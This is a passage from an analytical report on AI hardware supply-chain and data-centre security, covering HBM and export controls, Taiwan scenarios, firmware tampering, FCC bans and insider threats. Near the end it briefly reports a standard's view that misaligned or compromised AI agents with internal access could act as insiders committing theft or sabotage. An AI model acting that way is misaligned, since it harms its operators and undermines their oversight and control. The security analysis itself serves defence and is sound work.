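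HBM is also a rare example of fast substitution in an advanced part. SK Hynix had trouble getting its newest generation, HBM4, approved by customers, and between the first and second quarters of 2026 its share fell from 58% to 50% while Samsung's rose from 21% to 33%. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung then overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion in revenue against $7.6 billion. Bernstein inferred this from regional export statistics, so the exact figures are uncertain. Samsung could gain share this quickly because, unlike a newcomer, it already had factories and a product that customers were testing.

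### Export controls against China

The United States has used the same supply chain to hold back China. Since 2020, factories anywhere have needed a US licence to use American tools or software to make chips designed by Huawei, China's leading maker of accelerators. The rules cover nearly every advanced factory, including TSMC's, because nearly all of them use such tools. The United States restricted exports to China of advanced accelerators and the machines to make them in October 2022, and of HBM in December 2024. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China.

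This closely fits Farrell and Newman's chokepoint effect. A few companies form the hubs, the United States has legal authority over what they use, and its Commerce Department can enforce a ban through its licensing system. The United States and its allies have in effect imposed on China the kind of cut-off that American analysts fear their own country could face.

China has responded by building substitutes, with mixed results so far. IDC figures cited in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) show that Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators to China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and its share of the market fell to 34%. Huawei shipped 572,000, up 86%, for a share of 28%. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect Chinese chips to displace Nvidia's and AMD's almost entirely.

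Unit counts overstate how far Chinese chips have replaced Nvidia's, because Nvidia's best chips do more computation than Huawei's. Nvidia's decline is also partly the result of Beijing discouraging companies from buying American accelerators. Hart places the best stable process at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, one to two generations behind TSMC's. SMIC's revenue rose 20% in the second quarter of 2026, but TrendForce attributes this mainly to consumer electronics and to supporting chips for AI servers and networks, so it's weak evidence of progress in accelerators.

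Memory may be the tighter limit. The Chinese firm CXMT raised its share of the DRAM market from 4% to 10% in a year, yet no Chinese company appears in Counterpoint's figures for HBM. Six years after the rules against Huawei, China can meet much of its own demand with weaker chips but still can't match the best ones. This is one of the longest records of how slowly the most advanced steps can be replaced. The controls also have a drawback for the country that imposes them, because they give Chinese chipmakers a home market with less foreign competition.

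China also has leverage, earlier in the supply chain. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, China refines most of the world's rare earths and dominates a key step in making optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light for the links between racks. In October 2025 China announced that it would review, case by case, exports of rare earths for making chips at 14 nanometres or below. About a month later it suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China had obtained a concession without stopping any chip plants. Drezner defines a chokepoint by the bargaining advantage it gives, so by his definition this concession is better evidence of one than any market share.

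### A blockade or war over Taiwan

The world has never lost Taiwan's chip production, so estimates of the cost rely on scenarios. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, in the first year. That figure assumes the United States is drawn into the war, and it includes the effects of disrupted shipping, trade barriers and falling financial markets as well as the loss of chips. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a blockade without a war would cost about 5% of world output.

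*The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* (2022), by the consultancy Rhodium Group, found that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. Up to $1.6 trillion of this was the annual revenue of companies that depend on Taiwanese chips. Rhodium left out sanctions and military escalation, which helps explain why its figure is less than half of Bloomberg's for a blockade. The expected loss is smaller than the activity at risk, because companies would save some of their sales by redesigning products or using up stocks.

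Patel and colleagues cite a US government estimate that the 2021 chip shortage, which mostly involved older chips, cost the United States 1% of its GDP, or about $240 billion. They expect losing advanced chips to be far worse. Their own calculation is less convincing. They write that over a third of the largest companies' $2 trillion in revenue depends on TSMC, and equate this to 3% of US GDP. A third of $2 trillion is closer to 2%, and revenue includes foreign sales and purchased parts that GDP leaves out.

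They also think that rebuilding advanced chipmaking from nothing would take decades. TSMC's first Arizona plant took less than five years, but it had help throughout from Taiwan, where 87% of TSMC's employees work. Without access to those engineers and the Asian suppliers, a similar plant would take far longer.

None of these figures separates AI from the rest of the economy or gives the probability of a blockade. In Bloomberg's war scenario, China also loses almost 17% of its output, more than twice the US percentage loss. A threat that would hurt China this much to carry out is harder to use in bargaining than a licensing rule that a ministry can suspend after a month.

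### What the installed chips could still do

The world had AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, which would bring the total to 66 million by May 2027. If deliveries had stopped completely in May 2026, every existing AI service could have kept running, but the total would have stayed near 20 million, about 70% below the trend a year later.

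In a long embargo, wear would remove little of the existing chip capacity for the first few years and then most of it in about two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact lifetime is disputed. Because capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, chips more than two years old make up only about 9% of the total (1 ÷ 3.3²). If every chip failed after five years, three years without deliveries would remove just that 9%. The fourth year would remove another 21% of the original stock, and the fifth would remove the remaining 70%.

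The loss of growth would affect some companies much sooner. A lab that planned to train a model on next year's chips would have to postpone it or find the capacity elsewhere. As of May 2026, the leading labs used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, so they could have kept growing for a while by outbidding other users. A country with few accelerators and no access to new ones has less capacity to shift from other users, and it would be hit harder if someone destroyed its chips. This is a danger for Russia, whose Nvidia chips are hard to replace.

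## What technical tests and accusations show about tampered hardware

An embargo or blockade cuts off new equipment, but a supplier can also keep delivering equipment it has tampered with. Warnings about foreign equipment often merge these risks, although buyers notice a missed delivery at once and may not notice an altered part for years.

Cutting off supply and tampering with hardware also give a hostile state different kinds of power. China could stop selling batteries, win a concession and then resume sales. If it announced that it had tampered with the batteries, buyers would look for the changes and stop buying. Tampering is therefore a poor bargaining tool, but it suits spying, or sabotage held back for a war.

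Protecting against an embargo can worsen the risk of tampered hardware, and vice versa. A buyer who fears an embargo builds up a large stock, which may turn out to be full of altered parts. A government that bans a suspect supplier keeps altered parts out, but may cause the shortage it feared from an embargo.

### Where alteration can happen, and why inspection may miss it

A designer can hide a function in the plans, so every unit has it. A factory can depart from the plans or add a component. During shipping, someone can open packages and alter particular units. After installation, the supplier can still change how a part behaves by updating its firmware, the built-in software that starts a device and runs its basic functions. A part that passes inspection on delivery can therefore become unsafe later.

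Thorough inspection is slow and often destroys the part, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If someone has altered one unit in a thousand, an inspector who dismantles 50 at random has about a 5% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) of including an altered one. A 95% chance would take about 3,000 units. If the alteration is in the design, every unit carries it and the inspector needs only one, but still has to recognise the change among billions of transistors. An attacker who alters every unit also risks discovery by any customer.

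Manufacturers miss even accidental defects, although they have the full designs and a strong incentive to find them. Guo and Tomlinson warn that many defective chips pass factory tests and later produce wrong results without any error message, a problem called silent data corruption. An inspector without the designs is unlikely to do better at finding a change that someone has deliberately hidden. Operators can reduce the danger with software checks, hardware screening and redundancy, which may also catch some sabotage.

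Harris and Harris think that screening helps, but not enough against an attacker who controls much of the supply chain. They redacted the techniques they had in mind, so outsiders can't assess this claim. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence is to control every step from mining the minerals to installing the finished part. No country is close to doing this for AI hardware.

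### The management controller

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's main board. Administrators use it to monitor, restart and repair the server remotely, even when the server is switched off. It has its own network connection and runs independently of the server's operating system. Guo and Tomlinson explain that it can change start-up settings, install firmware and control how the server boots.

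Controllers need this access because administrators who manage thousands of machines can't walk to each one that fails. But an intruder who takes over the controller gains much of the same power over the server, and security software there may not detect it. Malicious firmware can also survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk. Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware tampering among the most significant threats to AI data centres, though they base this on what firmware can do rather than on a count of incidents.

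The Harrises report that the Taiwanese firm ASPEED makes 70% of the world's BMC chips, including those in every Nvidia DGX server. They expect that Chinese intelligence is already targeting the company, which is plausible, but they present no evidence that anyone has tampered with an ASPEED chip. The supply risk is easier to establish, because a blockade of Taiwan would hold up a part that nearly every server needs, much as the Nexperia dispute held up car production.

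The best-documented problem with these controllers came from AMI, an American company that writes firmware for them. In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed a flaw that let attackers bypass the login remotely. SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns AMI BMC Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild* lists HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo among the affected brands and notes that AMI released patches the same month. On 25 June the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited.

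It was the first BMC flaw in that catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. Eclypsium sells firmware security, so it gains from the attention, but CISA lists a flaw only when it has evidence of exploitation. CISA's alert doesn't identify the attackers or the victims, so it's unclear whether the flaw ever affected an AI data centre.

Nothing public suggests that AMI planted the flaw. An intruder can use an accidental flaw as easily as a planted one, but the buyer needs to know which it is before trusting the supplier to fix it, because a dishonest supplier might replace a planted flaw with another. A careful saboteur would make a planted flaw look like a mistake, so investigators usually need other evidence of intent, such as internal documents or a component with no legitimate purpose.

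Evidence of tampering can take decades to appear. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to governments around the world. Journalists published the full story only in 2020, after obtaining internal histories. Governments do tamper with products, and a lack of public proof doesn't show that a product is clean.

### Accusations and the evidence for them

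Each of the best-known accusations combines several claims, some much better supported than others. In the table, "demonstrated" means that outsiders can check the evidence or that a responsible agency has confirmed it. "Reported by officials" means that officials have acted on or described evidence they have not published.

| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| Attackers have exploited a flaw in management controllers | Demonstrated |
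| Chinese agents implanted chips on Supermicro server boards | Unsupported in public |
| Some Chinese inverters and batteries contain undocumented radios | Reported, but only by unnamed people |
| The radios are there for sabotage | Unsupported in public |
| US authorities seized a Chinese transformer in 2019 | Reported by officials |
| Chinese transformers contain back doors | Unsupported in public |
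| xAI's Memphis site imported Chinese transformers | Demonstrated |
| Nvidia's H20 chips contain back doors | Unsupported in public |

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had arranged for factories to add tiny chips to server boards made for the US company Supermicro. According to the article, the chips could communicate with the management controller, and the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The article relied on unnamed sources, including government officials. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt their denials. Investigators hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware.

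Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer one in 2021. The attack it described is technically possible, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. The altered boards were reportedly in nearly 30 companies, so the continued lack of a sample is stronger evidence against the story than it would be against a claim about a few altered units.

The next accusation concerned inverters, which convert direct current into alternating current and connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. In May 2025 TechCentral carried a Reuters report that US experts had taken apart Chinese inverters and found communication devices that the product documents did not list. They had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. The report relied on two unnamed people, who would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts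 had found.

The US Department of Energy did not confirm the discoveries. A spokesman said manufacturers often fail to document what their products can do, and that undocumented functions "may not have malicious intent". A manufacturer might, for example, use one circuit board in several products and leave an unneeded radio on it. In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, the security expert Schneier (2025) called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for more detail and credible named sources.

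An undocumented radio would still be a security problem, whatever the reason for it, because it could bypass the firewalls that utilities use to block outside commands. Experts told Reuters that control of 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption in Europe. The grid operator PJM coped with the sudden loss of 3.8 gigawatts of demand in July 2026, but that doesn't show that a grid could cope with losing as much generation, or with repeated attacks. The experts' estimate may be right, but the public evidence doesn't show that anyone controls that much power.

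The claim about transformers has even less public support. The Harrises write that "back-door electronics are known to have been installed" in Chinese-made transformers, but their only linked source appears to be a Christian Broadcasting Network news story. In 2019 US authorities seized a Chinese transformer on its way to a substation in Colorado, for reasons that remain classified. A 2021 US intelligence report called Chinese transformers in the grid "a cyber vulnerability risk", which is a judgement about what could happen.

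Oligarch Watch's *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware*, an investigation of the Memphis site of Elon Musk's xAI, describes these events. Customs records show that an xAI affiliate imported 2,218 tonnes of transformers from China in at least eight shipments. xAI did not respond to a request for comment. The records are good evidence of where the equipment came from, but they don't show whether anyone altered it. Oligarch Watch's discussion of that risk relies partly on the Harrises' sentence and the Reuters story, so its article doesn't independently support either.

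China has made a similar accusation against an American company. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with US export rules and be sold in China. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, and remarks by unnamed American experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It published no technical findings, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches.

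A proposal to require tracking doesn't show that existing chips can be tracked. Similarly, many American warnings rest on Chinese laws that oblige companies to help the intelligence services, which isn't evidence that any equipment has been tampered with. Both governments have reason to be cautious about equipment that a rival could compel a company to alter, but neither has shown the public an altered device.

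### Technical defences and their limits

Hardware identity checks use a secret cryptographic key in each device to prove that it is the unit the manufacturer built. They can expose counterfeit or swapped parts but may miss a part altered at the factory. With signed firmware, the device rejects any version that lacks a valid digital signature from the supplier. Guo and Tomlinson recommend building on a hardware root of trust, an unchangeable component that verifies software before the server runs it.

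These checks work well against an outsider who tries to install malicious firmware. But a signature shows only who approved the software, not whether it is safe. In 2020 Russian intelligence inserted malicious code into an update from the US software company SolarWinds, which signed it as usual and sent it to about 18,000 customers. Approved firmware with an accidental flaw also passes these checks.

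The Department of Energy wants suppliers to provide a software bill of materials, a list of all the components in a program. The list helps a buyer find products that share a newly discovered flaw. It helps much less against a dishonest supplier, who can leave a hidden component off it.

Buying from several suppliers protects availability better than confidentiality. If each of two suppliers independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, a site that uses both has a 0.25% chance of losing all its servers to tampering, compared with 5% if it relied on one. But the chance that at least one supplier is compromised rises to 9.75%, and one may be enough for an attacker to steal a model's weights.

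Different brands may also contain the same firmware. A buyer who split an order between HPE and Lenovo could still have had AMI's flaw in both, so the Harrises want variety in firmware as well as chips. They also want a simple American alternative to ASPEED's controllers that outsiders can easily audit, with government purchase guarantees to create demand.

Domestic production makes it harder for a foreign government to pressure a factory and easier for the buyer's own government to inspect it. But the Harrises expect the move to domestic production to take years. Producing hardware domestically also doesn't prevent mistakes, as AMI's flaw shows, and a domestic factory may still use foreign components.

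Since no check catches all tampering, operators also need to limit what a compromised part can do. They can keep the management network separate and watch it for unexpected traffic. Accelerators that shut down when they overheat add protection even if nobody discovers the tampering.

### Bans on foreign equipment

The United States has increasingly turned to bans. The Federal Communications Commission keeps a Covered List of equipment that it must bar on national security grounds. Most electronic devices need the commission's authorisation before anyone can import or sell them, and new equipment on the list can't get it. The list began in 2021 with named Chinese companies such as Huawei. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes how it expanded from particular suppliers to entire categories of foreign technology.

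| Date | Addition to the list |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Foreign-made drones and their critical components |
| March 2026 | Foreign-made consumer routers |
| July 2026 | Foreign-made inverters and advanced mobile robots |

The category bans apply to every foreign country, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that China is widely understood to be the target. Models that already had authorisation can stay on sale. For the companies it names, however, the commission moved in June 2026 to bar imports of older approved models too, according to FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026).

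In its inverter notice, the FCC (2026) quotes a government finding that identifies two risks: the lack of a secure US supply of inverters, and remote connections that foreign firms could use to switch inverters off or collect data. The quoted passages describe what such access might allow but cite no altered device. Ma (2026) reported in *US working on ban targeting Chinese energy inverters*, an article for China's state-run Global Times, that the Chinese embassy had accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security.

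The ban was also hard to reconcile with supply, since manufacturers with US headquarters accounted for only 7% of US inverter shipments in 2020, according to projectfinance.law's *Foreign Inverter Ban*. *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (Casper, 2026) reported that after 23 days the commission narrowed the ban to inverters that work in parallel with the public grid, reasoning that other inverters generally don't endanger the wider power system. Battery equipment that serves only a data centre and never feeds the grid therefore seems to fall outside the ban, although tampering with it could still shut down the site.

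The ban's exemptions partly reward American manufacturing. Stoel Rives' *It Happened* points out that the original exemption depended on a commitment to manufacture in the United States rather than on security. A product generally counts as domestic if it is made there and American parts make up more than 65% of its component costs. A cheap foreign communications chip could easily fit within the remaining 35%, even though it might be the part that most needs checking.

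A ban on optical transceivers would have affected AI data centres much more directly. In August 2026 the commission was drafting a ban on new Chinese transceiver models to prevent data theft, malware and disruption, according to Reuters' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026). The Commerce Department had earlier shelved its own restriction on Chinese data centre equipment after the trade truce of October 2025, according to Aaj News' *Trump administration plans ban on Chinese AI data center devices*.

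Chinese companies make two thirds of the world's optical transceivers, and Stanciuc (2026) warned in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* that an FCC ban on Chinese models might hurt US cloud companies. The ban would have left existing models on sale, so the shortage would probably have grown gradually as data centres moved to faster links. Lee and Cheng (2026) reported in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* that, as of mid-September, the new restrictions did not cover the transceivers. American data centres therefore kept their main source of supply and any risk of tampering that comes with it.

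## What court cases and surveys show about insiders

Bans on foreign equipment do not protect a data centre against people who already have authorised access to it. An insider is anyone who could misuse that access, including contractors and visiting technicians. Public knowledge of insiders comes mainly from court cases and industry surveys. The court cases give reliable detail about the few people who were caught. Surveys cover many more organisations, but they mostly measure how worried respondents are about insiders.

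### Motive and access

An insider who steals information usually copies it, so the owner may not notice. A saboteur stops or alters a system. A foreign intelligence service may coerce either one, for example by threatening their relatives. Vetting may miss such a person, who may have no debts, grudges or criminal record.

Many insiders cause damage by mistake, like the staff and contractors who failed to drain the cooling towers before the CME outage. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* traced 35% of breaches to insiders and attributed 73% of those mainly to errors, such as sending data to the wrong person. Deliberate misuse by insiders therefore accounted for at most about 9% of all breaches in the report. Verizon's figures cover exposed data in all industries, so they don't give a rate for AI companies or for sabotage.

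The harm an insider can do also depends on what they can reach. Researchers and engineers who work on a model may have access to its weights. Electricians, cooling technicians and guards usually don't, but they can reach the power and cooling equipment. A technician's sabotage would normally affect one site, whereas an engineer who secretly altered a model could affect every site that runs it.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish between executives and hands-on staff. Executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Junior researchers and engineers lack that authority, but they work directly on training data and weights, and their actions attract less attention. Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that has tested whether the main US computer-crime law covers an employee who corrupts a model through legitimate access.

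According to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), no federal rule requires background checks for staff with access to AI data centres, although commercial clouds that host federal AI systems must meet some physical security requirements.

### Four cases

| Case | Accusation | Outcome | Damage on the public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Theft of AI trade secrets | One year in prison, less a day | Nearly $190,000 in restitution; no product built from the files |
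| Intern at ByteDance | Sabotage of model training | Dismissal and a civil suit | ByteDance claimed 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) |
| Engineers at TSMC and a supplier | Theft of chipmaking secrets | Prison terms of 2 to 10 years | No published estimate of TSMC's loss |
| Christina Chapman, Arizona | Helping North Koreans get remote jobs at 309 US companies | Eight and a half years in prison | More than $17 million in income for the scheme |

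Ding's case concerns AI data centres most directly. He joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. He took knowledge of how to build and run an AI data centre. The charges did not mention model weights. By early 2023 he was acting as chief executive of his own AI company in China while still working for Google. He told potential investors that he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

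In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charge requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August for lack of such evidence but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's later dealings with Chinese state bodies. Chhabria called it "too great a leap" to infer from those dealings what Ding had intended months earlier, Courthouse News reported.

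Ding was sentenced to prison and fined $2,500, Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). His lawyers had argued that Google suffered no actual loss, citing the judge's finding that he never used the documents to build a product, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the files to anyone.

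The US government has continued to treat the case as a matter of national security. In October it sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026). The government can impose such sanctions without proving a crime in court. Ding was appealing his conviction at the time, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

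The small loss is only partly reassuring. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Yet Ding copied files for almost a year at one of the world's most capable technology companies, and could still download them to his own computer in December 2023. A disciplined thief with a buyer waiting could have done far more harm in that time.

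Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese firm that sells TSMC chipmaking equipment. Over about two years he persuaded former colleagues to give him secrets of TSMC's 2-nanometre process so his new employer could improve its machines and win more orders. TSMC found irregularities in an internal investigation and reported them in July 2025. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reports that the court also fined the subsidiary NT$150 million, about $4.8 million. In July 2026 Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected appeals by two of the former TSMC employees, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

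No hostile state seems to have been involved. The trial judge said Chen mainly wanted to "improve his personal work performance", according to Newsday, and Tokyo Electron said that neither the court nor its own inquiry had found organisational involvement. Chokepoints probably attract this kind of theft because many suppliers compete to sell to the same factory.

The ByteDance case is the only one of the four about sabotage. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. According to rumours in China, the incident involved more than 8,000 accelerators and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses. ByteDance called these figures greatly exaggerated and said its commercial models were unaffected. In November it sued the intern for 8 million yuan. The company had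 an interest in both the denial and the claim, since it wanted to reassure customers in October and recover damages in November. The lawsuit does not prove its allegations, and the true cost may lie outside the range of these figures.

Chapman helped insiders who worked under false names. North Korea has skilled programmers apply for remote jobs with stolen identities, mainly to earn money for the state. Chapman kept their employers' laptops at her home so the workers appeared to be in the United States. Some of these workers also steal. The Justice Department said in 2025 that one had taken export-controlled data from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI equipment. A remote worker can't touch a pump but may get access to code or the software that manages the machines.

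Sentence length is a poor measure of the damage, because pleas, national laws and what prosecutors can prove about intent all affect it. A former engineer who pleaded guilty to stealing missile-detection technology received 46 months, according to the US Department of Justice, about four times Ding's term. In another US case, a conspirator in the theft of semiconductor design data was sentenced to time already served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

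### What prosecutions miss

Most public cases involve theft, but this doesn't prove that theft is the most common insider crime. A thief has to keep the stolen files somewhere, and investigators can find them. Sabotage can look like a worn bearing or a software bug. Suppose insiders commit 100 thefts and 100 acts of sabotage, and investigators recognise half the thefts but only 5% of the sabotage. The public would then see ten thefts for every act of sabotage.

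Employers also settle many cases privately. ByteDance confirmed the intern's dismissal about two months after it happened, and only once rumours had spread. The American Security Project says that companies rarely report physical intrusions at data centres because no rule requires them to. Insiders who cause harm by honest mistake are the largest group, but they rarely appear in court because prosecutors have little reason to charge them.

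None of the four cases involves a technician who damaged cooling or power equipment at an AI data centre. This is only weak evidence that such sabotage is rare, because large AI sites are new and the public record is incomplete. Accidents at ordinary data centres are better evidence of what a person with access to this equipment could do, because they show how much disruption one missed procedure can cause.

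### What the AFCOM survey measured

AFCOM, an association of data centre professionals, surveys its members every year about the threats they face. *The New Front Line* (Kleyman, 2026) reports that 61% of respondents to the 2026 survey placed human threats, "internal or external", among their top concerns, compared with 58% for ransomware. Human threats ranked first overall for the first time in ten years. The 61% figure is often quoted as the share of respondents who ranked human threats first, but respondents could evidently name more than one top concern.

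The American Security Project describes what appears to be the same answer differently, saying that 61% of professionals cite "physical security" as a leading threat, up from 40% in 2024. Human and physical threats differ, since an employee who copies files from a desk at home is only a human threat and a wildfire is only a physical one. If the question changed between the two years, the rise from 40% might partly reflect the new wording.

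Neither version of the figure isolates insiders, because "external" people include burglars, protesters and foreign agents. The gap between 61% and 58% is also small. With 500 respondents, for example, each percentage would have a margin of error of about four points. The changes operators made are more informative than how they ranked their fears. Kleyman reports that 84% had changed their physical security requirements in the previous 12 to 24 months, most often by adding surveillance, vetting vendors and contractors more strictly, and strengthening perimeters.

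The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insider breaches are five times as frequent as external ones, while Verizon's figures imply that outsiders cause nearly twice as many data breaches as insiders. The two sources probably count different events. The American Security Project also reports that NERC, the grid standards body, rated insiders as the most serious threat in a January 2026 assessment of the bulk power system. Nobody has published an equivalent rating for AI data centres.

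### Why screening flags mostly innocent people

Suppose an AI company has 10,000 staff, of whom five are malicious. Its screening programme detects 80% of malicious people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

malicious people flagged = 5 × 0.80 = 4

innocent people flagged = 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100

The programme flags about 104 people, of whom only four, or 4%, are guilty, and it misses one malicious person. It is still useful because it narrows the search from 10,000 people to 104. But a manager who treated a flag as proof would punish 25 innocent people for every guilty one.

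Another independent test with the same accuracy would leave about three guilty people and one innocent person flagged. It would have about a 60% chance of clearing at least one of the four guilty people, and on average the company would miss nearly two of the five in total. In practice, the tests are rarely independent. For example, several monitoring systems may all flag someone who works odd hours because of a sick child.

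False alarms also accumulate. If the company repeats the original screening every year and the errors are independent, about 490 innocent people will come under suspicion at least once in five years. A small group is easier to screen. If only 100 people can access the weights, the same error rate produces one false alarm per round, and the company can interview everybody.

These rates are invented, and real ones are hard to measure because nobody knows how many malicious insiders go undetected. An 80% detection rate is probably too high for a check made before hiring. Ding began copying files three years after he joined Google, so even a perfect check of his intentions in 2019 might have found nothing. A check can also examine the wrong person. In 2024 the security training firm KnowBe4 hired a North Korean worker after four video interviews and a background check, which found no problems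 because the worker was using a real American's stolen identity.

### Staff tiers and the two-person rule

The draft SL5 standard, meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states, concentrates the strictest checks on the few people with the most dangerous access. Thiergart and colleagues sort every job into one of five Sensitivity Levels (SenL), according to how close it brings someone to protected models and security-critical infrastructure.

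| Level | Main checks and duties |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background disclosure form, confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Also a duty to report foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and referees, and notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Also special rules for custodians of model weights, intensive monitoring and restrictions after leaving |

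Employers would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. The limits on second jobs are relevant to a case like Ding's. He could have left his Chinese company off a form, but the rule would have given Google a reason to look for one and grounds to act before anyone proved a theft.

Only SenL-5 staff may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be there at all times. Critical operations on model weights also need approval from two people. In the company with five malicious people among 10,000, the chance that a randomly chosen employee is malicious is 1 in 2,000, but the chance that both members of a random pair are malicious is about 1 in 5 million.

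Accomplices don't meet at random, however. Chen recruited people he already knew at TSMC, and a foreign service could try to recruit both members of a pair. Companies can make this harder by rotating the pairs. The rule also fails if the second person approves requests without reading them. When it works, it catches honest mistakes as well as malice.

A two-person rule can delay urgent work on plant and equipment. The NIST guidance on which the draft builds tells organisations to consider this danger when a situation needs an immediate response. A dense rack may have only about three minutes of ride-through time, and Microsoft's night team in Sydney was too small even without a two-person rule. An operator could let one technician start a standby pump but require two to disable a safety control.

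The draft may not cover that technician in any case. Its two-person rule for entry applies to areas that process or store protected information, which can exclude a pump room with no network path to that information. Operators could still assign plant engineers to a high level because they have access to critical infrastructure. Version 0.1 leaves much of the detail to a separate document.

Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough. A company can check public records and interview referees, but it cannot search intelligence files for a candidate's contacts with a foreign service. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may need classified government contracts, arrangements for sharing information or a new law. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on input from more than 20 leaders from industry,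 government and other fields, lists vetting for access to sensitive AI capabilities as a priority, but not as one of the ten most important. This suggests that the experts saw more value in technical protections and in sharing information about incidents.

Government vetting would help, but it has failed too. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow, on and off, for more than 20 years while he worked for the FBI. Such failures are part of the case for the two-person rule, which limits what a person can do even after passing every check.

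Thiergart and colleagues also count misaligned or compromised AI models as insiders, because an AI agent with access to internal systems could commit theft or sabotage too. The first version of their work contains no measures specific to this threat.

### The dispute over nationality

Harris and Harris, who studied the security of a possible US superintelligence project, argue that Beijing can put pressure on the many Chinese citizens who work at American AI labs, including through relatives in China. The concern has some basis. Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services, and in 2023 a New York jury convicted three men for their parts in a campaign that used a former Chinese official's elderly father to try to force the official to return home from New Jersey. That case had nothing to do with AI, though, and none of the four cases above involved proven coercion.

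Nationality would also have been a poor filter in those cases. It would have flagged Ding, a Chinese citizen, but Chapman is American, the North Koreans presented themselves as Americans, and the TSMC secrets went to a subsidiary of a Japanese company. Suppose that 3,000 of the 10,000 employees in the earlier example are Chinese citizens, including four of the five malicious people. Excluding all 3,000 would remove those four, along with 749 innocent people for each one. The screening programme also found four, with 25 false alarms for each, and it led to an investigation instead of a dismissal.

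The US Justice Department started its China Initiative in 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade-secret theft. In 2021 MIT Technology Review identified 77 cases and about 150 defendants under the initiative. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only 19 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the others concerned academics who had allegedly failed to disclose ties to China, and several of those cases collapsed. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, but that share understates the prosecutors' success because some defendants were abroad and had never stood trial.

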